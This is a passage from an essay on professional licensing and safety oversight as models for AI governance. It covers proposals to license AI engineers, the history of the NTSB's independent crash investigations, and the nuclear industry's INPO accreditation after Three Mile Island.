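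Candidates first had to pass the general examination in engineering fundamentals. IEEE-USA InSight notes that many competent software engineers lacked the background for it, and the ACM had raised much the same objection. But a better first examination would probably not have attracted thousands more candidates, because most software engineers worked for private companies that did not need licensed staff. A candidate could spend years qualifying for a credential that few employers wanted. States and insurers, by contrast, relied on the credential that boiler inspectors held.

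NiFhaolain and colleagues report that every Canadian province and territory instead reserves the title "software engineer" for licensed people, but that regulators have had trouble controlling the work itself because it overlaps with ordinary software development. A company can give an unlicensed employee the same tasks under a different title.

### Proposals to license AI engineers

Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, wants the people who build AI to be licensed, which is separate from licensing the organisations that audit it. Her Lawfare article *Setting a Higher Bar* (Sharma, 2023) proposes making AI engineering a profession, with degrees from accredited universities, a mandatory licence, codes of conduct, and a board that can fine members or end their careers. Courts would judge engineers accused of malpractice by the customary standards of their field. An engineer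 who did not check training data for privacy violations, for example, could face a complaint from a colleague.

She argues mainly that engineers know what is happening inside AI companies and have somewhat different interests from their employers. A licence would let them refuse an instruction to skip safety checks, because by obeying they could lose their livelihood and expose the company to a lawsuit. Employers would probably pay for malpractice insurance, which would give them another reason to avoid risky instructions. A professional body could also require engineers to share safety findings that companies now keep confidential.

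Two other proposals would regulate different groups of people. Writing in the Law Gazette in 2023, the barrister Jacob Turner and the policy specialist Tristan Goodman suggested regulating anyone who develops AI systems "in the course of business", whatever their job title. They took the idea from British finance, where the rules depend on what people do. NiFhaolain and her co-authors would license only an "AI Architect", who would have to sign off certain systems at each stage of development and deployment. Programmers could work without a licence, and the law would protect the architect from dismissal for refusing to sign. This proposal is the closest to the engineer's seal, and far fewer people would need a licence.

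Sharma describes professionalisation as familiar from "every other form of engineering, from civil to electrical". The electrical example is weak support, since only 9% of electrical engineers were licensed in 2012. Her proposal would go well beyond what most American engineers accept.

Critics say AI is too young a field to have an agreed body of knowledge or standards that a board could enforce. Sharma replies that professions begin with crude minimum standards and improve them. She says some already exist for AI, including basic statistical competence, tests for bias, and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. In an interview published by Fordham University, she adds that a professional standard can accommodate several schools of thought if each has scientific support.

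The history of engineering supports her in part. Texas licensed engineers for decades without an examination, so a state can start before the knowledge is settled. But the designers of the St. Francis Dam consulted the accepted references of their day, and the dam still failed. Licensing lets a state penalise people who ignore established knowledge, such as the engineers in Kansas City who skipped a calculation. It protects much less against dangers that experts do not yet understand, and those may be the more serious ones for the most capable AI models.

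Sharma calls barriers to entry the biggest criticism of licensing. Licensing boards consist largely of practitioners, who have an incentive to keep newcomers out and may be reluctant to punish colleagues. She suggests barring practising members from the board or filling half its seats from other disciplines. Texas tried a milder version in 1981, when it added three members of the public to its engineering board. They take part in everything except reviewing licence applications, where the risk of excluding competitors is greatest. Engineering licences have only a small effect on wages, probably because the exemption lets unlicensed engineers compete. That offers little reassurance about a licence that every AI developer would need, because it would leave no unlicensed competitors.

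Some also worry that licensing would slow innovation. Sharma accepts that fewer products might reach the market but thinks research could continue freely, as it does for drugs. She also argues that licensing companies or products would favour large incumbents, whereas a licensed engineer could leave and start a competitor. Turner and Goodman expect the benefits to outweigh the drawbacks, partly because people would trust regulated developers more. None of the three estimates how large the benefits or drawbacks would be.

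Large teams build AI systems, and executives decide what to build and when to release it, so no one individual is responsible. Sharma answers that executives lack the expertise to know what is feasible, and compares them to hospital managers, who set budgets but cannot order a doctor to commit malpractice. The architect that NiFhaolain and her co-authors propose would address the problem more directly, by making one person answer for the team's work.

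The Hyatt case shows that the law can hold an engineer responsible even when the fatal change came from another firm. But it was fair to hold Gillum responsible because a competent engineer could have calculated the load on the connection and seen that it was too high. An AI architect cannot similarly calculate whether a model will behave safely once millions of people use it. The architect could still sign a statement that the team had run particular tests and reported the results honestly. That would be useful, but the public might easily mistake it for a promise that the system was safe, which was the ACM's concern about software.

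Sharma expects the industry to resist licensing less after serious harm. She says doctors opposed licensing until patients began suing them in large numbers, then lobbied for it because a professional standard protected them in court. AI companies might support licensing for the same reason. They might also follow Texas industry, which left the licence in place but obtained an exemption for its own employees. With a similar exemption, an AI licence would cover independent consultants but not the staff who build the most capable models.

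## Air crashes and the independent accident investigator

Boiler inspectors and licensed engineers try to prevent accidents by controlling who does the work and how. Commercial flying also produced experts whose work begins after a crash. In the United States, many of them work for the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that cannot write a safety rule, fine an airline or revoke a licence. Congress took almost fifty years to arrive at that arrangement.

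### Secret findings

Under the Air Commerce Act of 1926, the Department of Commerce's new Aeronautics Branch licensed pilots, certified aircraft, set up navigation aids, enforced safety rules and investigated crashes, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Accident Investigation*. The branch was also supposed to help a young industry grow. Its investigators therefore had to criticise their own colleagues if they traced a crash to a faulty beacon, and they risked frightening away an airline's passengers if they blamed the airline.

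The act required the department to publish the causes of accidents. *The "Rock"* (Johnson, 2000) describes how the Branch released detailed reports at first, but switched to publishing general statistics twice a year after pilots, manufacturers and airlines protested. Senators objected, especially after the Commerce secretary admitted that he had told an airline the cause of a crash. One asked why he had not told the families of the dead. In January 1930 a Central Air Lines aircraft crashed near Fairfax Airport, and the company's employees destroyed the wreckage as soon as they could move the bodies. The department inspector who had given them permission explained that "we are trying to sell aviation to the public" and that a wreck lying around made a bad impression.

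Officials' other, better reason for secrecy was that witnesses spoke more freely in confidence. Senator Hiram Bingham gave the example of a fatal crash that investigators could not explain, since the pilot was good and the aircraft well maintained. Then a friend of the dead pilot told them privately that the two had been drinking before the flight. Bingham thought the friend would probably have said nothing if his words could have become public and been used in a lawsuit.

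On 31 March 1931 an airliner lost a wing and crashed in Kansas, killing all eight people on board, including Knute Rockne, the country's most famous football coach. Under great public pressure, the Department of Commerce announced that a propeller had broken. Five days later it withdrew this explanation because searchers had found the propeller in the ground beneath the engine, and it blamed ice instead. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, the department's Aeronautics Branch eventually settled on a flaw in the aircraft's design and banned the model from passenger service until the flaw was corrected. The reversals embarrassed the department, but it never went back to full secrecy.

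Congress changed the law in 1934. Time reported that the department could now hold public hearings and compel witnesses to testify under oath, and that it had to publish its findings whenever an accident caused death or serious injury. In return, nobody could use those findings in a lawsuit for damages.

### Senator Cutting's crash

At about 3:30 a.m. on 6 May 1935, a Transcontinental and Western Air (TWA) airliner crashed near Atlanta, Missouri, killing five people, including Senator Bronson Cutting of New Mexico. Two Commerce Department officials investigated. According to the *Report of the Accident Board* by the department's Bureau of Air Commerce (formerly the Aeronautics Branch), they heard 59 witnesses within six days and collected 907 pages of testimony. The department had inspected the aircraft in February and licensed both pilots, so the officials were partly checking their own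 department's work.

The bureau put most of the blame on the airline. A Senate committee then held its own hearings, which Time covered in 1936. TWA's president testified that the government's radio beam at Kansas City had been switched off while the pilots were trying to find their way through fog. A former official said he had lost his job after telling his superior, and later the committee, that the navigation system was in a deplorable state. Both men had an interest in blaming the bureau, and the committee cleared the government employee who looked after the airway near the crash. The bureau replied with a vote of confidence from more than 1,000 pilots, which Time also reported. That was weak evidence too, because the bureau controlled the licences of the pilots it surveyed.

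Congress concluded that the bureau was reluctant to admit that its own rules and procedures might have contributed to accidents, and that it worked too closely with airlines and manufacturers to be objective. The pilots' union, the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), had been making a similar argument. *Accident Investigation* (Freeze, 2021), an article in the union's magazine, traces that argument to a night in December 1934 when both engines failed on a flight piloted by ALPA's president, David Behncke. He came down in the treetops and survived, but was convinced that if he and his co-pilot had died, investigators would have blamed "pilot error".

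Pilots had good reason to care who investigated crashes, because whoever explains a crash also influences whose work has to change. The bureau kept the pilots' union, ALPA, out of its investigations on the ground that ALPA was not an interested party. In Abbott's terms, this was a contest over jurisdiction.

### A board that lasted two years

In 1938 Congress moved civil aviation out of the Department of Commerce and gave it to a new Civil Aeronautics Authority. A separate three-member Air Safety Board investigated crashes, and its first appointee was the vice-president of the Air Line Pilots Association. The board's independence was limited because, according to the National Archives' *Records of the Civil Aeronautics Board*, it reported its results to the Authority, which also had to approve the board's rules for reporting accidents.

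President Roosevelt abolished the Air Safety Board on 30 June 1940 and gave its work to a new Civil Aeronautics Board. In *Statement on the Civil Aeronautics Authority Under the New Reorganization Plans*, Roosevelt (1940) complained of friction among the aviation agencies, particularly inside the Air Safety Board. He also argued that the investigators were "helpless" to prevent an accident from recurring because they could not change a rule or suspend a certificate. The new board could do both, so it could act on its own findings.

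Pilots and airlines blamed the reorganisation for a series of crashes, telling Time that the airlines had gone 15 months without an accident under the old system and had suffered four fatal ones since. But with so few accidents, the cluster could easily have been chance. In one of the four, near Salt Lake City in November 1940, ten people died after a government radio beam malfunctioned. The beam had been faulty for about three hours, and none of the four people assigned to monitor it had noticed. The Civil Aeronautics Board published these findings in a 120-page report that strongly criticised the government's own radio staff, so in this case, at least, losing the separate board had not made investigators timid.

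### From the Grand Canyon to an independent board

On 30 June 1956 a TWA Super Constellation and a United Air Lines DC-7 collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. Both crews were flying under visual rules, which left them to see and avoid each other. The FAA's *Civil Aviation and the Federal Government* lists 65 midair collisions in the United States between 1950 and 1955. Traffic had more than doubled since the war, and the government had done little to expand air traffic control.

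Planning for reform had already begun. According to *Air Law*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, President Eisenhower had appointed Edward Curtis to study the problem in February 1956, four months before the collision. Curtis warned of "a crisis in the making" and proposed an independent aviation agency. The airlines' trade association endorsed the idea in November 1957. In the spring of 1958, military and civil aircraft collided twice within about a month, and Congress passed the Federal Aviation Act that August. This fits Kingdon's account well, since the accidents created the urgency but the proposal and some of its supporters already existed.

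The act created the Federal Aviation Agency, later renamed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), to run a single system of air traffic control and write the safety rules. The Civil Aeronautics Board continued to investigate accidents but no longer wrote the safety rules. This separated the two jobs, although Congress was mainly trying to fix the management of airspace.

When Congress created the Department of Transportation, it included the FAA in the department and moved accident investigation to a new board, the NTSB, which opened in 1967. The NTSB was part of the same department but could reach its own conclusions. In 1974 Congress removed the board from the department. The NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board* quotes the reasoning that an investigator had to be "totally separate and independent" from every other federal agency. The department regulated transport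 and ran parts of it, so any serious accident might be partly its fault.

| Period | Who investigated crashes | Who wrote the safety rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1926–1938 | Department of Commerce | Department of Commerce |
| 1938–1940 | Air Safety Board | Civil Aeronautics Authority |
| 1940–1958 | Civil Aeronautics Board | Civil Aeronautics Board |
| 1958–1967 | Civil Aeronautics Board | FAA |
| 1967–1975 | NTSB, inside the Department of Transportation | FAA, inside the same department from 1967 |
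| Since April 1975 | NTSB, as a fully separate agency | FAA |

The new agency's first 185 employees came from the Civil Aeronautics Board's safety bureau, according to the State Aviation Journal's *National Transportation Safety Board Marks 50 Years of Saving Lives*, so it did not have to wait for a profession to form. The industry also trains people for the work. ALPA runs a four-day course in which pilots practise on the hull of a donated Boeing 727. Crash investigation therefore has specialised knowledge and its own training, but investigators need no licence and answer to no professional body. The NTSB became the model for the Cyber Safety Review Board and for bills that would create an AI investigation board.

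### One investigation, step by step

Suppose an engine breaks apart soon after take-off and the airliner crashes in a field. The airline has to notify the NTSB immediately and leave the wreckage as it is, except where rescuers need to move it. The NTSB decides how large an investigation the accident needs and, for a major crash, sends a "Go Team" of specialists. If there are signs of a crime, the police or the FBI may join the investigation, and they take over if the crash proves to be a crime.

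The team sets up a command post, usually in a hotel. At an opening meeting, the investigator-in-charge divides the work among groups, each led by an NTSB specialist. Separate groups might examine the engines, the maintenance records, the weather and the work of air traffic control. The flight recorders go to Washington, where other teams study them. Under a 1957 rule, the first widely used flight data recorders stored the time, airspeed, altitude, heading and vertical acceleration. The government had required recorders twice before but dropped the rule both times, first because of wartime material shortages and then because nobody could supply a reliable device.

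The NTSB does not have enough staff to do all this alone. It has about 400 employees and, according to the NTSB's *The Investigative Process*, handles about 1,200 aviation accidents and incidents a year. A single major crash may need more than 100 technical specialists, according to its *Aviation Investigation Manual*. Most of them come from organisations the board names as "parties" to the investigation. In this example the parties would probably include the airline, the engine and airframe manufacturers, and the pilots' and flight attendants' unions. The FAA is always a party by law.

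According to the NTSB's *The Party System*, a party must contribute technical expertise that the investigation needs. An engine maker's expert, for example, might identify a broken blade from a few fragments, which could take an outsider much longer. A party cannot send lawyers or anyone who works on litigation, and its experts report to the NTSB during the investigation. The investigative groups meet every evening to compare progress, without reporters or lawyers present.

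Less than 10% of an investigation takes place at the crash site, according to AIN's *A glimpse at how NTSB conducts investigations* (2007). The team leaves after one to three weeks and continues its work in laboratories, factories and written records. For example, a laboratory might find a fatigue crack in a blade, and maintenance records might show that a mechanic had inspected and passed the blade two months earlier.

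The head of each group then writes a factual report. The parties check it for errors, and the NTSB puts it in a public file. After that, only NTSB staff analyse the facts and draft the final report, although each party may submit its own view of the cause, which also goes into the public file. In a major case, the board's five members discuss the draft at a public meeting and vote on the probable cause. The president nominates the members and the Senate confirms them. The NTSB aims to finish within 12 to 24 months, but one investigation took four and a half years.

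The probable cause in this example might be the fatigue crack and an inspection method that could not detect it. The board would then issue recommendations, perhaps asking the FAA to require an ultrasonic test and the manufacturer to redesign the blade. NTSB staff track the replies, sometimes for decades.

### Keeping cause apart from blame

Under federal rules, the NTSB does not investigate to determine anyone's "rights, liabilities or blame", as the National Agricultural Aviation Association's *NTSB Investigation Process* notes. The bar on using its conclusions in court dates from the 1934 amendment. If a passenger's family sues the engine maker, their lawyers cannot show the jury the board's analysis or finding of probable cause.

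One purpose of the rule is to get better evidence. The mechanic in the example is more likely to admit that he hurried the inspection if the board's conclusion cannot decide a lawsuit against his employer. The rule also protects the investigators. If their reports could settle claims worth hundreds of millions of dollars, every party would have a stronger reason to fight over each sentence, and investigators might avoid any conclusion they could not defend under cross-examination.

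Critics in 1930 said that secrecy gave airlines an immunity that other forms of transport did not have, and that widows and orphans suffered for it. The 1934 compromise met much of this objection. Families can read the whole report and use the underlying facts, but they have to prove their case with their own experts, which costs money, and a jury may reach a different conclusion from the board. The protection does not prevent a prosecution or stop the FAA from taking away the mechanic's licence.

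Most other countries also investigate the cause of a crash separately from who is to blame. They do so under Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, a set of standards maintained by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. The country where the aircraft crashed normally leads the investigation. The countries where it was registered, designed and built, and the country of its operator, can each send a representative with technical advisers. When an American-built airliner crashes abroad, the NTSB therefore usually takes part. But Annex 13 depends on national governments to apply it, and in some countries prosecutors take control of the wreckage and recorders before safety investigators can examine them.

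### Reporting the crash that nearly happened

On 1 December 1974 TWA Flight 514 hit a ridge at Mount Weather, Virginia, on its way to Dulles Airport near Washington, and all 92 people on board died. A controller had cleared the flight for its approach while it was still far from the airport. The crew took this as permission to descend to 1,800 feet, which was too low to cross the ridge safely. About six weeks earlier, a United Air Lines crew had misunderstood a similar clearance and narrowly missed the same ridge. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's.

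The FAA began collecting reports of such near misses in 1975. Pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA arranged for NASA, which has no power over pilots, to run what became the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA's analysts read each report, contact the sender if they need more detail, and then remove anything that could identify the people involved.

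Pilots also get limited immunity. If someone breaks a rule unintentionally and sends in a report within ten days, the FAA will not impose a fine or suspend the licence, although it can still record the violation. The immunity does not cover crimes, accidents, or people whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. A pilot who strays into restricted airspace by mistake therefore has a good reason to report it.

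NASA had received more than 300,000 reports by about 2001, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, which also says that, based on the data, more than two-thirds of aviation accidents and incidents stem from human performance. Voluntary reports are a poor basis for such a figure, because the offer of immunity encourages people to report their own mistakes but gives them no similar reason to report a worn part. The reports are much more useful for revealing a kind of hazard that nobody had noticed, such as an ambiguous phrase in a clearance, since one good report may be enough to reveal it.

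### Investigators who depend on the companies involved

The party system gives a manufacturer's experts early access to the evidence in a case that may cost their employer a lot of money. They could influence the result without lying, by suggesting tests that are likely to implicate the pilots or by not mentioning an old problem with a similar part. In the late 1990s the NTSB commissioned a study of its party system and staffing from RAND, an American research institute. RAND warned that the prospect of lawsuits gave parties conflicting interests, and that the board's overworked staff needed more training and help. It recommended that the NTSB turn more often to universities, government laboratories and other outside experts.

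The NTSB defends including interested parties in its investigations mainly by arguing that nobody knows an engine as well as the people who designed it. Parties also watch each other. If the engine maker blames the mechanic, the airline's experts and the mechanics' union have good reason to challenge the evidence. Excluding parties created distrust in the 1930s, when officials investigated without the pilots' union and pilots suspected them of blaming dead crews.

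This defence is strongest when the parties have opposing interests and roughly equal knowledge. It is weaker when they would all prefer the same answer, or when only the manufacturer understands the part that failed. In those cases the NTSB needs enough expertise of its own to recognise a misleading explanation, so RAND's concerns about staffing matter as much as the rules on who may be a party.

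### Recommendations that bind nobody

The NTSB cannot order the FAA, an airline or a manufacturer to do anything. By August 2024 it had issued more than 15,500 recommendations on all forms of transport and closed over 12,700 of them. It reports that recipients carried out 82% of the closed recommendations, or about 10,400, which is roughly two-thirds of all it had issued. About 2,300 were closed without being carried out, and about 2,800 were still open. The 82% figure doesn't measure how long recipients took to act or whether they adopted the most important proposals.

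Roosevelt's complaint of 1940 therefore still has some merit. But an investigator with the power to write rules would sooner or later have to investigate a crash that one of its own rules had helped to cause. The FAA also has to consider what a rule would cost and whether the equipment is available, which crash investigations are not designed to determine. Without formal power, the NTSB relies on publicity and Congress.

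The NTSB's investigation of a collision in Washington is a recent test. On 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet and an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. Ryan (2026) reports in *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill* that the NTSB attributed the accident to systemic problems, including airspace design, air traffic control procedures, and safety oversight by both the FAA and the Army. If the FAA, which regulates that airspace and runs its air traffic control, had led the investigation, it would have been examining its own work, as the Bureau of Air Commerce was in 1935.

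The NTSB issued 50 recommendations. It later judged 11 of the FAA's 33 responses "unacceptable", according to AVweb. One dispute concerns ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their positions. Aircraft in busy airspace must already carry ADS-B Out, which transmits these broadcasts. The NTSB wants them to carry ADS-B In too, which receives the broadcasts, shows pilots the traffic around them and can sound an alarm. In the NTSB's simulations, ADS-B In could have alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before impact and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before.

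The FAA has acted on some of the NTSB's concerns. It has issued a directive to keep helicopters and airplanes apart, finished reviewing helicopter routes in four major cities and begun reviews in six more. But it has not said whether it will require ADS-B In. The NTSB has also pressed Congress to act. The Senate unanimously passed one safety bill in December 2025, and the House passed a different one in April 2026, after the NTSB objected that the original House version left out the ADS-B In requirement. Congress had not agreed on a common text when it left for its August recess, 18 months after the collision.

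## Three Mile Island and the accreditation of nuclear training

The operators at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, already held federal licences when one of its two reactors lost cooling water on 28 March 1979. They misunderstood what was happening, and about half of the reactor's core melted. In response, American utilities set up a body to inspect each other's plants and approve their staff training courses.

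The accident began when pumps failed and the pressure in the reactor rose. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure, then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A light on the control panel showed only whether the control system was signaling the valve to open. When the light went out, the operators thought the valve had closed.

No gauge measured the water level in the reactor, so the operators relied on the level in the pressuriser, a connected tank that normally holds a cushion of steam above the water. With the valve at the top of that tank stuck open, its level rose while the reactor was losing water. The operators had been trained never to let the tank fill completely, because without the steam they could lose control of the pressure. They therefore cut back the emergency pumps, which had started automatically and were replacing the lost water.

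President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician, to investigate. The Kemeny Commission called the operators' training greatly deficient. The training might have been adequate for running the plant normally, but it included too little on serious accidents. Nobody had also warned the operators in Pennsylvania about a similar incident in 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The same kind of valve had stuck open there, and the crew had cut back the pumps for the same reason. That reactor was running at low power and suffered no serious damage.

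A licence could not fix these problems. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors and their operators, examined candidates individually. A candidate could fail the questions on emergency procedures and still pass if their average was high enough. A stricter examination would still have tested what experts considered important, and few experts had thought hard about small leaks. The licence also did not cover the mechanics and technicians whose mistakes could start an accident. The Kemeny Commission recommended that the government accredit training institutions for operators and their supervisors, but the industry wanted a different accreditor.

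### Inspection by other utilities

The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta in December 1979 and pay all its costs. Its first chief executive was Eugene Wilkinson, a retired admiral who had commanded the first nuclear submarine. INPO writes standards for running a plant and sends teams, including staff from other utilities, to check whether each plant meets them.

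Evaluators take notes as they watch people at work, compare the notes with INPO's standards, then draft findings and recommend changes. In 1985, for example, evaluators found that managers at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania spent too little time observing and correcting their staff, and recommended that the managers visit the work areas more often. At the end of a visit, INPO presents the results to the utility's senior executives. It also grades the plant, now on a scale from 1 (the best) to 4. In the 1980s, the scale ran to 5. A plant with a poor grade can expect a follow-up visit, and its next full evaluation may come early.

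INPO does not publish the grades, but it shows them to utility chief executives, who are likely to care about their peers' opinions. At a closed session every year, the executives see a ranking of the industry from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*.

Insurers see the results too. As a condition of cover, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) required Peach Bottom's owner, the Philadelphia Electric Company, to have INPO send NEIL every evaluation report. INPO's president, Zack Pate, mentioned this requirement in a letter that the company's president, John Austin (1988), later forwarded to the NRC. NEIL could therefore use INPO's findings much as Hartford had used those of its own boiler inspectors. Pate did not say whether a bad grade raised the premium.

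Joseph Rees argued in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that after Three Mile Island, the industry's leaders believed a disaster at any one plant would seriously damage all the utilities. That belief could explain why competent utilities would pay to inspect the others, and why weak ones would accept it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that there are 50 utilities. An accident costs the plant's owner $2 billion and each of the other 49 utilities $100 million, because the public turns against nuclear power and the government imposes new rules. The others lose $4.9 billion, or about 70% of the industry's loss. A utility that considers only its own $2 billion will spend too little on safety from the industry's point of view, so the others have good reason to check its work. These figures exclude harm to people who live near the plant.

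Rees called this arrangement "communitarian regulation" and thought other industries could learn from it. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*, he saw four themes in the Kemeny recommendations: management involvement, normative systems (shared standards of conduct), learning from experience, and professionalism. These depend on how a whole company behaves, which is hard to assess by examining individual operators.

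### Accrediting the course as well as licensing the operator

INPO set up an accreditation process in 1982 and required every utility to seek approval for its operator, maintenance and technical training, according to the American Nuclear Society. The article *Accreditation* describes three steps. The utility compares its courses with INPO's criteria and corrects any weaknesses, an INPO team evaluates the courses, and a board decides whether to accredit them. The National Nuclear Accrediting Board held its first formal meeting in August 1983 and accredited five programmes at Duke Power's Oconee station.

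The criteria are based on the "systems approach to training", a method the industry borrowed from the military. Training staff first analyse a job to identify what a person must be able to do. They then set learning objectives, design the course around them, test the trainees, and revise the course if people who passed it still make mistakes at work.

One task for a control-room operator might be to recognise a relief valve that has stuck open. The objective could be to identify the leak from several instruments within a few minutes, even when one is misleading. Trainees would practise on a simulator, and instructors would fail anyone who cut back the emergency pumps. If a crew at another plant later misread a similar leak, the instructors would change the exercise. The method could have prevented the mistake at Three Mile Island only if someone had listed this kind of leak as a task.

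The industry wanted to keep control of this system. In 1982 Congress told the NRC to issue training regulations or "other appropriate Commission guidance" within a year. When NRC staff proposed a rule in February 1984, Wilkinson warned that it would "end the march to excellence". According to the NRC's *Training and Qualification*, the industry feared that utilities would settle for the government's minimum. But in a dispute over how much experience each shift should have, NRC commissioner Victor Gilinsky wrote that "the industry is not yet capable of policing its members."

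The industry avoided new federal training rules at first. In January 1985 a senator proposed a national training academy. In March the NRC endorsed INPO's programme in a policy statement and promised to hold off new rules for two years if the utilities carried it out. By September INPO had set up its own academy, the National Academy for Nuclear Training, to run the accreditation process, and within five months it had accredited 131 programmes at 31 sites. Pate promised to name any utility that missed its deadlines.

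Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued the NRC because it thought a policy statement did not meet the 1982 law. It lost its first case on timing but won the second in April 1990, when a federal appeals court held that the NRC had to set mandatory requirements. NRC staff drafted a detailed rule, which the commissioners unanimously rejected as "highly prescriptive". The rule they issued in April 1993 made the systems approach compulsory for nine categories of workers who do not need a licence. A separate rule already covered licensed operators.

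The new rule changed little at plants that already had accreditation, because the NRC had said that any programme accredited under the industry's criteria would comply. But a utility that left the industry's scheme would now have to satisfy the NRC directly.

| Control | Who decides | What it covers | What can happen after a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's licence | NRC | One person | The operator cannot run the reactor |
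| Accreditation | National Nuclear Accrediting Board | A training programme | The board can put the programme on probation |
| INPO grade | INPO | The running of a plant | Other chief executives see the result |
| Plant's operating licence | NRC | The reactor and its owner | The NRC can fine the owner or shut the plant |

Accreditation must be renewed, and the Utilities Service Alliance, a group of plant operators, reports four-year renewals. The process also applies to closed plants whose owners want to reopen them. One such plant, Palisades in Michigan, obtained accreditation for training in operations, maintenance, chemistry, radiation protection and engineering, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades training centre gains INPO accreditation*.

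NRC staff monitor INPO, the NRC's industry partner, by joining its training reviews and attending board meetings. According to an early NRC note, INPO sent a programme to the board only when it was confident of approval. A high approval rate would therefore reveal little about how strict the board was. In 2003 an NRC observer heard board members ask INPO staff how probation would harm a plant, just before the plant's managers came into the room. The NRC raised this with INPO because concern about that harm could influence the board's decision.

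None of this made operators a self-governing profession. They have specialised training and controlled entry, but the NRC, INPO and the operators' employers decide who may work and who has to leave.

### Peach Bottom

INPO faced its hardest early test at Peach Bottom, where operators slept in the control room. Most of this chronology comes from Pate's letter of 11 January 1988 to the chairman of a special committee of the company's board.

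| Date | INPO | NRC |
|---|---|---|
| December 1984 | Found declining performance and told the top executives | |
| December 1985 | Found very low standards and gave the lowest grade, 5 | |
| June 1986 | | Criticised management and asked the chief executive to come to Washington |
| Autumn 1986 | Raised the grade to 4 | Chairman met the chief executive privately |
| 31 March 1987 | | Ordered the plant to shut down |
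| September 1987 | Lowered the grade to 5 again | Rejected the company's claim that the problems lay mainly at the plant |
| January 1988 | Told the board that senior managers were to blame | |

INPO recognised early that the company's leadership was a problem. Its 1984 evaluation described supervisors who would not confront poor work and plant managers who feared that head office would overrule them if they did. In April 1986, after the company's operators made a control-rod error, Pate complained that the company had not taught them about similar earlier errors at other plants. INPO had counted 431 shortfalls at the plant, and in another warning, quoted in Three Mile Island Alert's *Peach Bottom Chronology*, Pate told the chief executive that performance would not improve "until you personally acknowledge the need".

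The warnings did not produce enough change, and neither did the $200,000 fine the NRC imposed on the company in June 1986 for repeated operator errors. The NRC also described a "generally complacent attitude" among the operations staff.

Six General Electric engineers exposed the sleeping. The company had put them on the shifts in late 1986 to make the operators more professional, which the operators resented. The engineers first reported the sleeping to management, and when that failed they told the NRC. *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988) states that the NRC confirmed that operators had slept and had at times left the control-room area unattended, and then suspended operations. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Plant Ordered Closed* reported that the sleeping had gone on for at least five months.

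INPO's evaluators had noticed staff reading unauthorised material, but outside visits are a poor way to catch people sleeping on the night shift. Even after the shutdown, the company refused to show INPO the interviews from an internal investigation until Pate insisted in December 1987. The interviews filled about seven inches of paper, and nobody had written an analysis of them. Witnesses described video games, rubber-band fights and everyone in the control room being asleep at once on one occasion.

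In his letter, Pate called the operators' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He objected that the company had removed shift staff and plant managers but apparently held nobody at head office to account. He also thought the recovery plan might satisfy the NRC without producing lasting change. INPO could not dismiss the executives, so Pate wrote to directors who could, and asked the company to send copies to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC's top officials.

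Austin forwarded the letter to the NRC on 29 January 1988. He wrote that it raised no new substantive issues, but that senior management accepted full responsibility. He also reported that the company had hired 29 people from outside. He resigned on 3 February, according to Three Mile Island Alert (2019), a campaign group that links his departure to INPO's criticism.

The NRC also proposed its largest fine to date, against the company, and its first ever against individual operators, 33 of whom faced penalties of $500 to $1,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*. It told the company that "all levels of plant management" knew or should have known that operators were sleeping on the job, the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed* reported. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric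 Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) listed corporate management's failure to find and correct the problem among the reasons for the shutdown, so by then the regulator shared much of INPO's diagnosis. The NRC allowed the plant to restart in April 1989, after its staff concluded that the changes had reached the "root causes", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

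At Peach Bottom, INPO was much better at diagnosing the problem than at disciplining a member. The plant kept running for 27 months after INPO's first warning in this chronology, and it stopped because the NRC ordered it to. INPO's letter probably carried more weight because the company by then needed the NRC's permission to restart. Peer pressure had worked poorly on executives who, by Pate's account, treated criticism as unfair. INPO may not always have the regulator's support, either. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* complains that the NRC was much more lenient about sleeping staff in 2007.

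### Did the training make plants safer?

The NRC tracked how often poor training contributed to human errors at American plants. Training accounted for 7.65% of the problems in 1999 and 3.54% in 2003, according to the NRC's *Annual Report on the Effectiveness of Training in the Nuclear Industry* (2004). The decline is encouraging, but training's share would also fall if other kinds of error became more common. The figures start two decades after Three Mile Island, so they cannot show what accreditation achieved in its early years.

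The figures are also rough. In 2003 the NRC recorded 4,378 human performance problems and attributed 166 to training, which is 3.8%, not 3.54%. It also reported that training problems and poor craft skills or work practices together rose from 20% of the total in 2002 to 36% in 2003, but the counts in the same report imply about 17% for 2003. The reported rise is therefore not reliable evidence that training got worse.

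Accredited plants could still make basic mistakes. At one plant in 2003, a grading error let operators who had failed a written examination go back to running the reactor. Ten plants had at least twice the national average number of training problems, and nine of them also stood out for human error in general, as one would expect if training depends on how well managers run the whole plant. The NRC nevertheless concluded that accreditation remained a reliable sign that utilities were following the training rules. It relied on accreditation and carried out special inspections of training programmes only when a plant's performance gave cause for concern, and it carried out none that year.

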